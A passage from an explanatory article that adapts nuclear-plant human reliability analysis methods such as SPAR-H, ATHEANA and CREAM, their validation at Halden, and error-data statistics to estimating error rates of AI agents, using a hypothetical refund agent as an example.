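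**Experience and training** transfers only partly to agents. SPAR-H counts less than about six months of relevant experience as low. An agent's experience comes mostly from its model's training, which the deployer usually cannot inspect and which stays the same from one job to the next. Changing the model can change the error rate on every kind of task, so it requires new base rates rather than a multiplier. The deployer can still vary how familiar a tool is and whether the prompt contains worked examples. Whaley and colleagues also count training as low when the simulator doesn't behave like the plant, and a model that learned an older version of a tool has a similar mismatch.

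**Procedures** correspond to the agent's instructions, company policies and tool documentation. SPAR-H distinguishes incomplete procedures, which lack needed information, from poor ones, which contain mistakes or are hard to use. A deployer can create the first condition by deleting the refund policy's clause on damaged goods, and the second by rewriting the clause incorrectly. SPAR-H multiplies the base error rate by 20 for incomplete procedures and by 5 for poor ones. For an agent, poor procedures could well need the larger multiplier, because the agent may search or ask when a rule is missing but follow a wrong rule without question.

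**Ergonomics** corresponds to the design of the tools: their parameter names, result formats and error messages. Whaley and colleagues classify a mismatch between a procedure and the equipment as a procedures problem. By the same logic, documentation that gives the wrong parameter name is a procedures problem, while a confusing result from a correctly documented tool is an ergonomics problem. A tool that returns out-of-date stock levels would count as misleading, the worst level.

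**Fitness for duty** mostly has no counterpart in AI agents. It covers fatigue, illness, drugs and distraction, and an agent that starts a new run carries over no tiredness from the last one. Bellay and colleagues matched fatigue to a task that needs more context than the agent can process, but the complexity factor already includes long contexts, so using both would count the same problem twice. Whaley and colleagues also list overconfidence, but in an agent, overconfidence is mostly a lasting trait of the model, so a measured base rate already includes its effect.

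**Work processes** covers supervision, communication and organizational culture. A single agent lacks most of these, but its work can involve handovers. One of SPAR-H's examples is a shift change at which the outgoing crew says too little about ongoing maintenance. Similarly, an agent may resume a job from a summary that leaves out an unfinished step.

The list also leaves out at least one condition that matters to agents, the wording of instructions. SPAR-H has no factor for wording because an operator will do the same thing whether told to "shut" or to "close" a valve, but the Princeton reliability study suggests that agents need one.

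### Three conditions tested on 15 models

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and processes cancellations for a simulated customer. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The newest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, so the results don't cover the stronger models released since.

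The team compared three conditions with the baseline, one at a time:

- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but kept all the information.
- **Tool faults:** each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.
- **Formats:** field names, dates and times changed form, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM.

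The score for each condition is the success rate under that condition divided by the baseline success rate, capped at 1. For faults and formats, most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and stayed high on GAIA. The effects of rewording varied much more. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The team's explanation is that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, while on GAIA the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search.

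The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults remain after all three retries, so an agent meets a lasting fault in about 2% of its calls. The high scores show that agents cope with occasional faults, but not how they would manage with a tool that fails a fifth of the time.

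A score near 1 can also conceal a large increase in errors, because it compares successes. The same score of 0.9 corresponds to very different error multipliers:

| Success at baseline | Success under the condition | Score | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 0.9 | 10.9 |

Scores for faults and formats stayed fairly stable across GAIA's three difficulty levels for most models. But success rates fall as tasks get harder, so a constant score below 1 means the error multiplier shrinks. A deployer who wants SPAR-H-style multipliers would have to recalculate them from the raw success rates, and these multipliers would apply to whole tasks, not single actions.

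Repeated runs also matter, because an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. For each task, the study measures consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, even though the team set most of them to always choose the most probable next token. A deployer who runs a task only once under each condition could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the condition.

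### How far one kind of task predicts another

Princeton's *Key Findings* warns that an agent reliable on open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa. It doesn't give a figure for the correlation between reliability on the two kinds of task.

The agents' confidence ratings were more useful on GAIA than on τ-bench. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. On GAIA, setting aside the least confident answers could raise accuracy at least modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A deployer who tested an agent on GAIA and then sent only its low-confidence airline cases to a human would probably miss many errors.

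Overall reliability also improved at different rates over 24 months of model releases, moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Some of this gap may come from the scaffold, the software surrounding the model, because the team used a different one for each benchmark. Two benchmarks are too few to establish which features of a task make results carry over.

### Conditions that overlap

Multiplying can count the same problem twice because working conditions tend to occur together. A complex job takes longer, for example, so an analyst may rate complexity as high and time as barely adequate. Whaley and colleagues tell the analyst to choose the main driver and leave the other factor at 1, unless each would cause trouble by itself. The main driver is time if a crew has five minutes to act, and complexity if it faces several malfunctions and contradictory instruments.

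Overlap can also distort the multipliers, a problem that Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) address in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*. Suppose poor documentation raises an agent's error rate from 1% to 4% and long contexts have no effect. In the deployer's logs, 80% of the jobs with long contexts also have poor documentation, compared with 20% of the others. The error rate is then 3.4% with a long context and 1.6% without, so long contexts appear to slightly more than double it. For a job with both conditions, a deployer who multiplies the two apparent effects predicts an error rate 8.5 times the base rate, when the true rate is 4 times the base rate.

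An experiment avoids this by assigning the conditions at random, or by running every task under every combination of them. That is hard with reactor crews, because there are few of them and they remember the last scenario, but an agent can attempt the same task from the same starting point thousands of times.

Double counting can still occur when effects are measured by experiment. If an agent without documentation spends tokens on trial and error and then runs out, the measured effect of missing documentation already includes the runs that hit the token limit. The deployer shouldn't add another multiplier for a tight budget that the missing documentation caused.

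### Conditions that interact

Two conditions interact when their combined effect differs from the product of their separate effects. The Princeton team tested its three conditions separately, so we can't tell from its results whether, for example, rewording hurts performance more when tools are also failing. That would require a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of conditions.

Suppose the deployer of the refund agent tests two conditions on its eligibility decisions: a missing clause in the policy, and ambiguous output from the order-lookup tool. The agent makes 2,000 decisions under each of the four combinations, with these invented results:

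| | Clear tool output | Ambiguous tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Complete policy | 20 errors (1%) | 60 errors (3%) |
| Missing clause | 80 errors (4%) | 400 errors (20%) |

The missing clause alone multiplies the error rate by 4, and the ambiguous output alone multiplies it by 3. Multiplying the base rate by both factors gives a predicted error rate of 12%, but the actual rate is 20%. Perhaps the agent relies on the policy to interpret unclear output, so it can't resolve the ambiguity when the clause is missing. If both conditions instead make the agent fail on the same difficult cases, the combined rate will be lower than the product.

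### Fitting the multipliers

Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate these effects. It models the logarithm of the odds of an error as a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

Here p is the error probability, x₁ is 1 if the clause is missing and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for ambiguous output. The base rate determines b₀. The multipliers for the missing clause and the ambiguous output are exp(b₁) and exp(b₂). If the interaction coefficient b₁₂ is zero, the model is exactly SPAR-H's correction formula, since both multiply the base odds by one number for each condition. The regression therefore estimates the multipliers and also tests SPAR-H's assumption that the conditions don't interact.

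In the example, the multipliers on the odds are 4.1 for the missing clause and 3.1 for the ambiguous output. Without an interaction, the model would predict an error rate of 11.3% when both are present. Matching the observed 20% requires multiplying the odds by a further 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.5 if the decisions are independent. The interval is wide despite 8,000 decisions, mainly because there are only 20 errors in the best conditions. Extra runs in those conditions would narrow it the most.

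Whether two conditions appear to interact can depend on whether we multiply odds or probabilities. If the base error rate is 20% and each condition alone raises it to 40%, multiplying probabilities predicts 80% when both are present, while multiplying odds predicts 64%. An observed rate of 64% would therefore indicate an interaction under the first calculation but not the second. The choice matters little when a good agent rarely makes errors, but a great deal when tasks are difficult.

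To get multipliers for single actions, the deployer can save the agent's context and the state of its tools just before a decision, then rerun only that decision under each combination of working conditions. Every rerun starts from the same correct state, so earlier mistakes cannot affect the result. The saved cases should come from many tasks, because 2,000 reruns of one refund would reveal little about refunds in general.

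A further refinement is to give each task its own base rate and let the multipliers vary between tasks. The more a multiplier varies, the less its average can be trusted on a new task. The Princeton results suggest that the multiplier for wording would vary a lot, since rewording did little harm on τ-bench but a good deal on GAIA.

Each added two-level condition doubles the number of combinations, so five conditions give 32 and eight give 256. A fractional design tests a carefully chosen subset. With five conditions, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate the base rate, the five separate effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. A multiplier fitted to one model may not hold for the next, so the deployer can repeat the experiment with the same cases and conditions when the model changes.

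## How the predictions compared with real reactor crews

Most of the numbers in THERP, SPAR-H and HEART come from expert judgment, and for decades nobody tested them on a large scale against reactor crews. An international group began the first major test in 2007. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the overall results.

Many of the predictions were poor, and how much that matters for AI agents depends on the cause. Crews are hard to study, and too few took part to provide much data. Both problems could ease with agents, because a deployer can rerun them as often as needed, but flaws in the methods would remain.

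### Fourteen crews and thirteen teams of analysts

Fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from the same plant, worked through accidents in the reactor simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Each crew had three people, fewer than in a real emergency, and used computer screens instead of the panels at their own plant.

Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 analyses. SPAR-H had two teams, and every other method had one. For each action, a team gave a probability of failure, the conditions it expected to cause trouble, and a description of how crews would go wrong. The teams made these predictions without seeing how the crews had performed, and the Halden staff assessed the crews without seeing the predictions. The analysts couldn't visit the plant or interview the operators, so they worked from documents and written answers to their questions. Before analyzing the second type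 of accident, the analysts discussed early results from the first, so they knew more about how these crews behaved.

In one accident, a tube ruptures in a steam generator, which transfers heat from the reactor's water to a separate circuit. The crew has to work out which of three generators is leaking, isolate it, cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew can't restore the supply, they have to start "bleed and feed", which cools the reactor by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves.

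Each accident had an easy and a complex variant. In the complex tube rupture, a steam line also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. In the complex feedwater accident, two of the three water-level gauges gave false readings.

| Action | Crews that failed, easy variant | Crews that failed, complex variant |
|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture: find and isolate the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
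| Tube rupture: cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Tube rupture: lower the pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Lost feedwater: start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lost feedwater: start it later, before core damage | no cases | 0 of 7 |

Crews often failed by missing a deadline. In the easy variant, all 14 crews found and isolated the leaking generator, but one took too long and four others finished with less than two minutes to spare. In the complex variant, half the crews missed the deadline but eventually found the leak. The feedwater results cover only ten crews because of simulator problems.

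The complex tube rupture also included the hardest action in the study. Seven crews had five minutes to notice that a relief valve was still leaking after they had closed it. All seven failed, because clear signs of the leak appeared only later. The other seven crews had a more obvious valve failure, and all succeeded.

### How crews came to fail or succeed

In the feedwater accident, crews following the procedure were supposed to start bleed and feed once the levels in two generators fell below 12%. Two gauges were stuck above that level, so the condition could never be met, however dry the generators became. The procedure also required crews to try to restore the water supply from another set of pumps, which the scenario made impossible. Of the seven crews that failed, two suspected the gauges but carried on with the pumps, three read the current levels without displaying the trend, and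 two displayed the trend but didn't react to it.

Only one of the three successful crews acted because it recognized the false readings. It had been slow to lower the pressure, which gave it more time to recognize them. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a different condition for starting bleed and feed. The NRC describes their success as spurious. A benchmark that checks only an agent's final result could also give credit for accidental success.

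The crews also moved through the same procedures at different speeds and by different routes, so their early choices changed the plant conditions they faced later. Most of the methods assume a typical crew and leave out this variation. Some of the variation is specific to people because it came from leadership, communication and how crews divided the work. But Princeton's low consistency scores show that runs of a single agent also differ. A deployer can measure this by repeating the task.

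### How far off the predictions were

The teams' predictions for the same action typically differed by a factor of about 100 in the tube-rupture accident and by a factor of 10 or slightly more in the feedwater accident, even after excluding the highest and lowest predictions. The teams had all received the same detailed descriptions of the events.

Some of the clearest errors came from two teams using ASEP, Swain's shortened version of THERP. The second row of the table is from a team that combined ASEP with THERP, and the other rows are from a team that used ASEP alone.

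| Action | Predicted chance of failure | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the leaking relief valve | 0.025 | 7 of 7 |
| Find the leaking generator, complex variant | 0.02 | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure, complex variant | 0.025 | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure, easy variant | 0.004 | 1 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed late, complex variant | 0.312 | 0 of 7 |

If the first prediction were right, the chance of seven failures in seven attempts would be less than one in 100 billion. The two predictions about lowering the pressure are less clearly wrong. If either were right, the chance of at least as many failures as the study observed would be about one in 20.

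Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, attribute much of the optimism to both teams' assumption that a crew already following a procedure had nothing left to diagnose. The teams therefore counted only the chance of carrying out the steps wrongly. ASEP lets analysts leave out diagnosis but gives too little guidance on when they should. In the simulator, crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps. When the ASEP-only team included diagnosis for the feedwater accident, it identified more of the real difficulties, but its estimate for the late start was too high.

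This flaw is in the method, so it would affect estimates for agents too. An agent with a written refund policy still has to decide whether a chipped kettle counts as "damaged", so an analyst who treats the decision as simple rule-following will underestimate the error rate.

Some teams described the difficulties correctly but still gave a low probability of failure. Methods that ask analysts to describe how a failure could happen generally produced better descriptions than methods that ask them to rate a list of conditions, but the NRC found that their probabilities were not reliably better. These methods had no dependable way to convert a description into a probability.

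Many teams also ranked the actions in the wrong order, although the predicted error probabilities for the tube rupture, taken together, fell from the hardest action to the fourth hardest. Some teams gave all the actions probabilities within a factor of two or three of each other, even when they described some actions as having no serious difficulty and others as having several likely causes of failure. Several teams told the organizers that they had done only limited checks of whether their numbers were reasonable.

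No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. Analysts often use simple methods for screening, where they rule out minor risks using deliberately high estimates. The NRC concluded that the study did not support using SPAR-H or ASEP in this way. A deployer who applied SPAR-H to an agent therefore couldn't treat the result as an upper limit.

### What so few crews can show

The study is much better evidence about difficult actions than about easy ones. From each failure count, the NRC calculated a range that should contain the true probability of failure with 90% confidence. When 7 of 10 crews failed, the top of the range was about twice the bottom, but when none of 10 failed, the range ran from 0.0002 to 0.17. Predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 would both agree with that result. Most predictions for the easier actions fell within these ranges, but the ranges were so wide that predictions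 were unlikely to fall outside them.

To get more information from the simulator runs, the organizers also ranked the actions by difficulty, using near misses and the problems they saw crews overcome. The ranking depends partly on their judgment, but they did not adjust it to fit the predictions.

According to the NRC, the study's evidence is strong only for failure probabilities above about 0.05 to 0.1. Many of the errors that concern a deployer are rarer than that. The study therefore can't show whether the methods' usual base rates, such as 0.001 for a SPAR-H action, are right even for people. This gap comes from scarce data, so testing agents instead of crews would narrow it more than the other gaps.

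### Recovery after a missed deadline

All seven crews that let the steam generators run dry in the complex feedwater accident later started bleed and feed in time to prevent core damage, one with only a minute to spare. Most of the teams had predicted a much higher chance of a second failure, because they used dependence rules based on THERP's, in which one failure makes the next more likely. As a result, the predictions tended to show the second deadline as harder to meet than the first, when it was easier.

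The adjustment more than tripled one SPAR-H team's estimate for missing the second deadline in the easy variant, from 0.058 to 0.19, although the team considered this failure unlikely. No crew missed the first deadline in that variant, so there was no result to compare with the estimate.

The situation had become simpler by the second deadline. Crews had 25 more minutes, and the fruitless work on the other pumps had ended. The false gauges now showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognize. THERP's guidelines for judging dependence are based on fixed features, such as whether the same people perform both actions, and don't account for what the crew learns between the two.

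Seven recoveries are enough to reject strong dependence in this case, but not weaker dependence. Under THERP's high level, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, and the chance of seven recoveries would be under 1%. Under the moderate level, that chance could be as high as 34%.

The flaw is again in the method more than in the people. An agent's situation can also become clearer after an error, for example when a payment tool rejects a wrong account number with a message that identifies the problem. The NRC's later IDHEAS-DEP guidance better matches what happened in the simulator, because analysts start with how the first failure changes the context.

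### When several teams use the same method

Because only one team applied nearly every method, a bad prediction at Halden could reflect either the method or the people using it. SPAR-H had two teams, and their differences were an early sign of how much the analysts matter. A team from the NRC treated most of the events as pure action, while a team from Idaho National Laboratory included diagnosis for every event in the feedwater accident. The NRC team also counted the false gauge readings as complexity, while the Idaho team counted them as poor ergonomics.

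With SPAR-H's maximum multipliers for those two factors, the first set of choices gives 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, while the diagnosis part of the second gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Analysts could agree about the plant and still differ by this factor of 100, because the manual supported both readings. Whaley and colleagues later advised including diagnosis in almost every case, which removes one source of the difference.

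A follow-up study, reported in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), tested this variation more directly. Nine teams of analysts predicted how four American crews would perform in their own plant's training simulator. Two teams used each of ATHEANA, SPAR-H, ASEP and a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, and the ninth used a hybrid. This time the analysts visited the plant, watched a crew train and interviewed the trainers.

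The study produced data on four actions. All four crews failed the hardest, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Most teams ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion over the two hardest. For most actions, the probabilities from teams using the same method differed by a factor of 10 or less, and SPAR-H was the least consistent method. Many teams again underestimated the probability of failure on the hardest action. All the teams identified the easiest action, but their probabilities for it varied widely, and Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts don't agree on an error rate for good conditions.

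The better results have several possible explanations. Some analysts had taken part in the Halden study, and most knew its findings. The analysts were also predicting the behavior of American crews, whose habits they knew better, and could collect information at the plant. The study can't separate these effects. Ranking four actions is also much easier than ranking nine.

Much of the remaining variation came from choices that the methods leave to the analyst. Analysts divided the work into different steps, made different estimates of the time needed, and disagreed about when to assume that a crew would correct its own error. In methods that calculate the probability of failure from the time available, a small change in the estimate of the time needed can greatly change the result. Some analysts also stretched a method's list of conditions to include a problem it didn't cover.

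For AI agents, measurement would remove some of these choices. A deployer can count errors with a policy clause present and with it missing, so two analysts don't need to agree on a multiplier for the missing clause. But people would still have to agree on where one action ends and what counts as an error.

### Why Kirwan's earlier results looked better

An earlier validation by Barry Kirwan, published in *Applied Ergonomics* in 1996 and 1997, was more favorable. Thirty British analysts estimated the probabilities of 30 errors without knowing the recorded rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quicker technique that Kirwan had developed for nuclear fuel reprocessing. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded value, and the estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts correlated significantly with the recorded rates.

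Part of the contrast comes from the different tests of accuracy. An estimate passed Kirwan's test if it was within a factor of 10 of the observed rate, which means above 0.07 for the feedwater action that 7 of 10 crews failed. Most of the predictions for that action were above 0.1, so they would have passed, even though many were too low for the NRC's test. The ASEP estimates of 0.025 and 0.02 for the two hardest tube-rupture actions would have failed both tests.

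The tasks also differed. According to the NRC, the few earlier comparisons with real data used tasks from outside nuclear control rooms. The Halden organizers hid information from the crews and set tight deadlines, which made it more important to predict how people would understand a confusing situation. The Halden results are therefore better evidence than Kirwan's about difficult tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

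A factor of 10 is still a large error for a long task. In the simple model from earlier, it can be the difference between a 90% and a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. More than a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's study were off by more than a factor of 10.

### Does the action or the situation cause the error?

Some critics thought that better tables and clearer instructions would not be enough. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, argued that the methods attached probabilities to the wrong thing. THERP assumes that the reliability of a job follows from the reliability of its steps, but it has no rule for when to stop dividing the job. If the steps have no natural size, it is unclear what the probability of a single step refers to. Dougherty argued instead that "context is everything" and took the term "contextual" analysis from Erik Hollnagel,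 another critic of the step-by-step approach.

His main example is an emergency at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators held off on a drastic step that the procedure required because they believed another plan would soon make it unnecessary, and the plan worked. The regulator treated the decision as a violation and shut the plant for 14 months, but the utility later changed the procedure to match what the operators had done. Whether the operators made an error depends on whether errors are defined as departures from procedure or as bad decisions. Deployers of AI agents face the same problem of definition when an agent ignores an instruction for a good reason.

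The Halden results support the importance of context. Starting bleed and feed was the same action in both variants, but no crews failed in one and seven out of ten failed in the other. A defender of the older methods could reply that performance shaping factors are meant to represent this kind of change. The disagreement is then about whether a short list of factors can capture the situations that matter.

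The false gauges show why this is difficult. The procedure required low readings from two of the three generators. That condition could still have been met with one false gauge, but not with two. A fixed multiplier for each faulty instrument would miss this, because the danger came from how the two faults combined with the procedure's wording. An analyst had to trace through the procedure with those readings to find it.

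#### ATHEANA's search for dangerous situations

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC developed, makes that search the center of the analysis. Analysts look for "error-forcing contexts", combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make a particular unsafe act likely. The probability of failure is then a sum over the contexts:

chance of failure = sum of (chance of each context × chance of failure in that context)

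Suppose the refund agent's order-lookup tool returns an outdated record in 2% of cases, and the agent then makes a wrong decision 60% of the time. In the other 98% of cases its error rate is 0.2%. The overall rate is

0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.014

The agent's average error rate is 1.4%, but about 86% of the errors come from the 2% of cases with outdated records, so the average doesn't describe either those cases or the rest well. Halving the error rate on the other cases would only reduce the total to 1.3%, while halving the number of outdated records would reduce it to 0.8%.

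At Halden, the ATHEANA team's descriptions matched what happened in most of the harder actions. Its probabilities were mostly a poor match for the tube rupture but very close for the feedwater accident, after the team had used feedback from the first round to adjust its approach. Some of the team's success came, in effect, from informal data, because one member was a former trainer who could recall roughly how many times in a thousand simulator sessions crews had made a given mistake. The NRC doubted that a less experienced panel would do as well.

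The test also did not cover ATHEANA's distinctive task, finding the difficult contexts, because the organizers had already chosen them. A deployer could measure both parts of the formula for an agent by logging how often each context occurs and rerunning the agent in it. These measurements would replace the expert panel's estimates, but the deployer would still have to identify the contexts to test, such as outdated records.

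#### CREAM's types of mental failure

Hollnagel's own method, CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), uses a more structured calculation. In the detailed version, the analyst classifies each part of a task as observation, interpretation, planning or execution, then chooses a likely type of failure, such as a delayed interpretation, which has a base probability. The analyst adjusts that probability for nine "common performance conditions", including available time and the quality of procedures.

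The CREAM team's descriptions were broadly right but not very specific. The team predicted the same three failures for every action: interpreting the symptoms late, choosing a wrong plan after too little diagnosis, and acting too late. It also gave easy and difficult actions very similar error probabilities.

Much of this follows from the numbers built into CREAM. Of its 116 multipliers for performance conditions, 62 equal 1, so they change nothing, and another 15 change the probability by only 20%. Context therefore had little influence on the result, even though CREAM grew out of the criticism about context. Four of the five types of execution failure also have the same base probability, 0.003, so choosing between them rarely matters. The team expected the standard procedure, which counts only the dominant type of failure, to give unrealistically low results, so it counted every type.

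Neither response solved the problem of quantification, and the CREAM team could not have worked out which situations to distinguish just by collecting more data about people. Agents depend on context at least as much as people do, but deployers can exactly recreate a situation they suspect causes errors and count the errors, so they can test each context on a list of possible ones.

### The case for using rough numbers

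Swain and other defenders of the older methods argued that an analysis can be useful even when its probabilities are rough, since it still ranks the risks and identifies what to improve. The NRC agrees that the relative sizes of the probabilities are enough to draw conclusions in many risk assessments. Even Dougherty agreed with Swain that analysts should begin with the tasks in a plant with detailed procedures, but he objected to how THERP turned those tasks into probabilities.

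The evidence that these methods help reduce errors is fairly good. Most of the Halden teams identified some of the real causes of difficulty. ATHEANA and MERMOS, a French method, both described possible failures in enough detail for plant staff to act on. Learning that two gauges with false readings can block a procedure is useful whether the chance of failure is 30% or 70%, because the remedy is the same.

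The argument about ranking is weaker, because many of the Halden teams ranked actions incorrectly. Teams were better at recognizing that a complex variant was harder than an easy one than at ordering a set of moderately difficult actions. The NRC therefore recommends that analysts check across the whole set of results whether similar actions have similar probabilities and harder ones have higher probabilities. This check takes little effort, and a deployer could apply it to estimates for an agent before collecting any data.

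Even a correct ranking supports only some decisions. If wrong approvals are the refund agent's most common costly error, the deployer knows which action to examine first. The deployer also needs rough probabilities to choose between halving those errors and improving the automatic check. If every estimate is ten times too low, the ranking is still correct, but an expected loss estimated at $6,000 a month is really $60,000.

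## How much data the estimates need

HRA relies on expert judgment largely because counts of human errors are scarce. Researchers have tried to replace these judgments with counts since at least the 1980s, with partial success. A deployer can collect counts for an AI agent much faster, but even many runs can contain little evidence.

### From event reports to simulator records

In the 1980s, the NRC's *Task HF7* program set out to collect human error data for risk assessments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent four years working on a common structure for databases of human error events. An early review, *Human Error Data Collection and Data Generation*, called valid and usable data "remarkably elusive".

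Several databases drew on reports of real events. In *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data*, Kim (2020) mentions a German project that got 37 error probabilities from plants' event reports. An error rate also requires the number of times the task was attempted, which is hard to get from such reports. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra cite a study of aircraft maintenance in which communication made up 16% of the factors behind errors. That figure can't be turned into an error rate, because the study doesn't report how often staff did the same work correctly.

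Training simulators make opportunities for error easier to count, because instructors know in advance what a crew should do. Two programs now collect most of the data. Plant staff enter the results of their own training sessions into the NRC's SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), which grew from 9,000 data points to 25,000 during the 2010s, according to the NRC. Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute study videos and logs of training sessions for HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction).

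| Database | What counts as one opportunity | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SACADA | an expected response, from one instruction to several procedure steps | about 25,000 |
| HuREX, first project | a "primitive task" within an instruction | 10,768 from 223 simulations |
| HuREX, second project | the same | 44,585 from 168 simulations |
| IDHEAS-DATA | varies with the original study | 27 tables |

The totals are not comparable, because SACADA and HuREX divide the work differently. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the instruction "Verify valve A has opened" contains two primitive tasks in HuREX: the supervisor asks for the check, and an operator reads the indicator. In SACADA, the people who write the training scenario decide how much work each expected response covers. HuREX also counts a departure from the procedure as an error only if it has a bad consequence,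 such as operating the wrong equipment, and counts a harmless departure as a success.

IDHEAS-DATA compiles results from many fields and sources, including simulators, air traffic control, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. Some entries show how an error rate changes with conditions. Pilots repeating instructions back to air traffic controllers made errors in 3.6% of transmissions with five key messages, 11% of those with 11, and more than half of those with over 20. Other entries are based on very little data. German maintenance records give an error rate of 1/33 for connecting a test cable. If that means one error in 33 attempts, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 16%. The NRC published the final version of IDHEAS-DATA in January 2025, and a handbook and verification of the data that July.

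### What the databases still lack

The largest gap in the data is for unusual conditions. SACADA describes each situation by factors such as workload and time pressure, which can combine in 60,000 to 3 million ways, depending on the type of mental work. The version that Kim and colleagues used had about 18,000 data points, so most combinations had none. Ordinary training also rarely covers large earthquakes, control-room fires or work outside the control room. The HuREX sessions lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short to show how crews recover from errors over several hours.

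As a result, the newest estimates still rely partly on judgment. *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists error probabilities drawn from HuREX for 21 kinds of primitive task, ranging from 0.00006 for telling a colleague to gather information to 0.015 for adjusting a control continuously. EMBRACE also accounts for recovery, and the 2022 paper names seven ways a crew might recover from an error. HuREX has data on only one of them, operators reviewing their own or each other's work. Most of the other recovery values are 0.5, 0.14 or 0.05, which are also THERP's values for high, moderate and low dependence.

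Simulator data may also not represent real work. Kim noticed that operators in training were somewhat negligent about minor tasks that didn't directly affect safety. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that error rates from simulators and from other sources, such as maintenance records, differ too much to ignore, and the NRC has not yet identified why. Plants join SACADA voluntarily, as the NRC notes, so the participating plants may not be typical.

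Kim and colleagues show that the estimates still depend heavily on the analyst's choices. They compared four estimates of the probability that a crew fails to start "feed and bleed", the emergency cooling that Halden's crews attempted. Three analyses of SACADA data gave 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061, and one of HuREX data gave 0.039. Much of the spread among the SACADA estimates came from different decisions about which past situations were similar enough to count. For the decision to start cooling, one analysis accepted only exact matches and got an error probability of 0.053. Another accepted similar situations, found 4 failures in 1,169 opportunities, and got 0.0034. The HuREX estimate also depends on judgment. The data gave 0.078, which the analysts halved because the crew might catch the error at a later step in the procedure.

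The four estimates still differ by only a factor of about three, compared with a factor of 10 or more between the teams at Halden. This comparison is rough because the plants and the definitions of the action also differed. Bye (2018) concludes in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* that data can't replace HRA methods, because analysts will always have to generalize from recorded situations to new ones.

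### What a clean record proves

At Halden, a clean record from a few crews was compatible with a wide range of error probabilities. A short calculation gives the top of such a range. If trials are independent, the chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the 95% upper bound:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

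For 14 crews without a failure, the approximation gives 21% and the exact calculation gives 19%. The table lists how many trials are needed to show that an error rate is below a given value. Each error during the trials increases that number.

| Rate to rule out | With no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
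| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |

The 99.9% success rate discussed earlier for a 100-step task corresponds to 1 error in 100,000 steps. Demonstrating it therefore takes about 300,000 steps without an error, and demonstrating a 99.999% success rate on the same task takes about 30 million.

An error rate is easier to estimate when errors are common enough to count. The refund agent got 10 of 2,000 amounts wrong, which gives an error rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24% to 0.92%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many trials.

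If an agent makes no errors, dividing errors by opportunities for error gives zero, which is too optimistic. Kim's team uses a standard statistical adjustment, the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an error and one opportunity. With no errors in 5,000 opportunities, the estimate is 0.5/5,001, or about 1 in 10,000. The upper bound is six times higher, so a deployer should report both.

### Can testing show very low failure rates?

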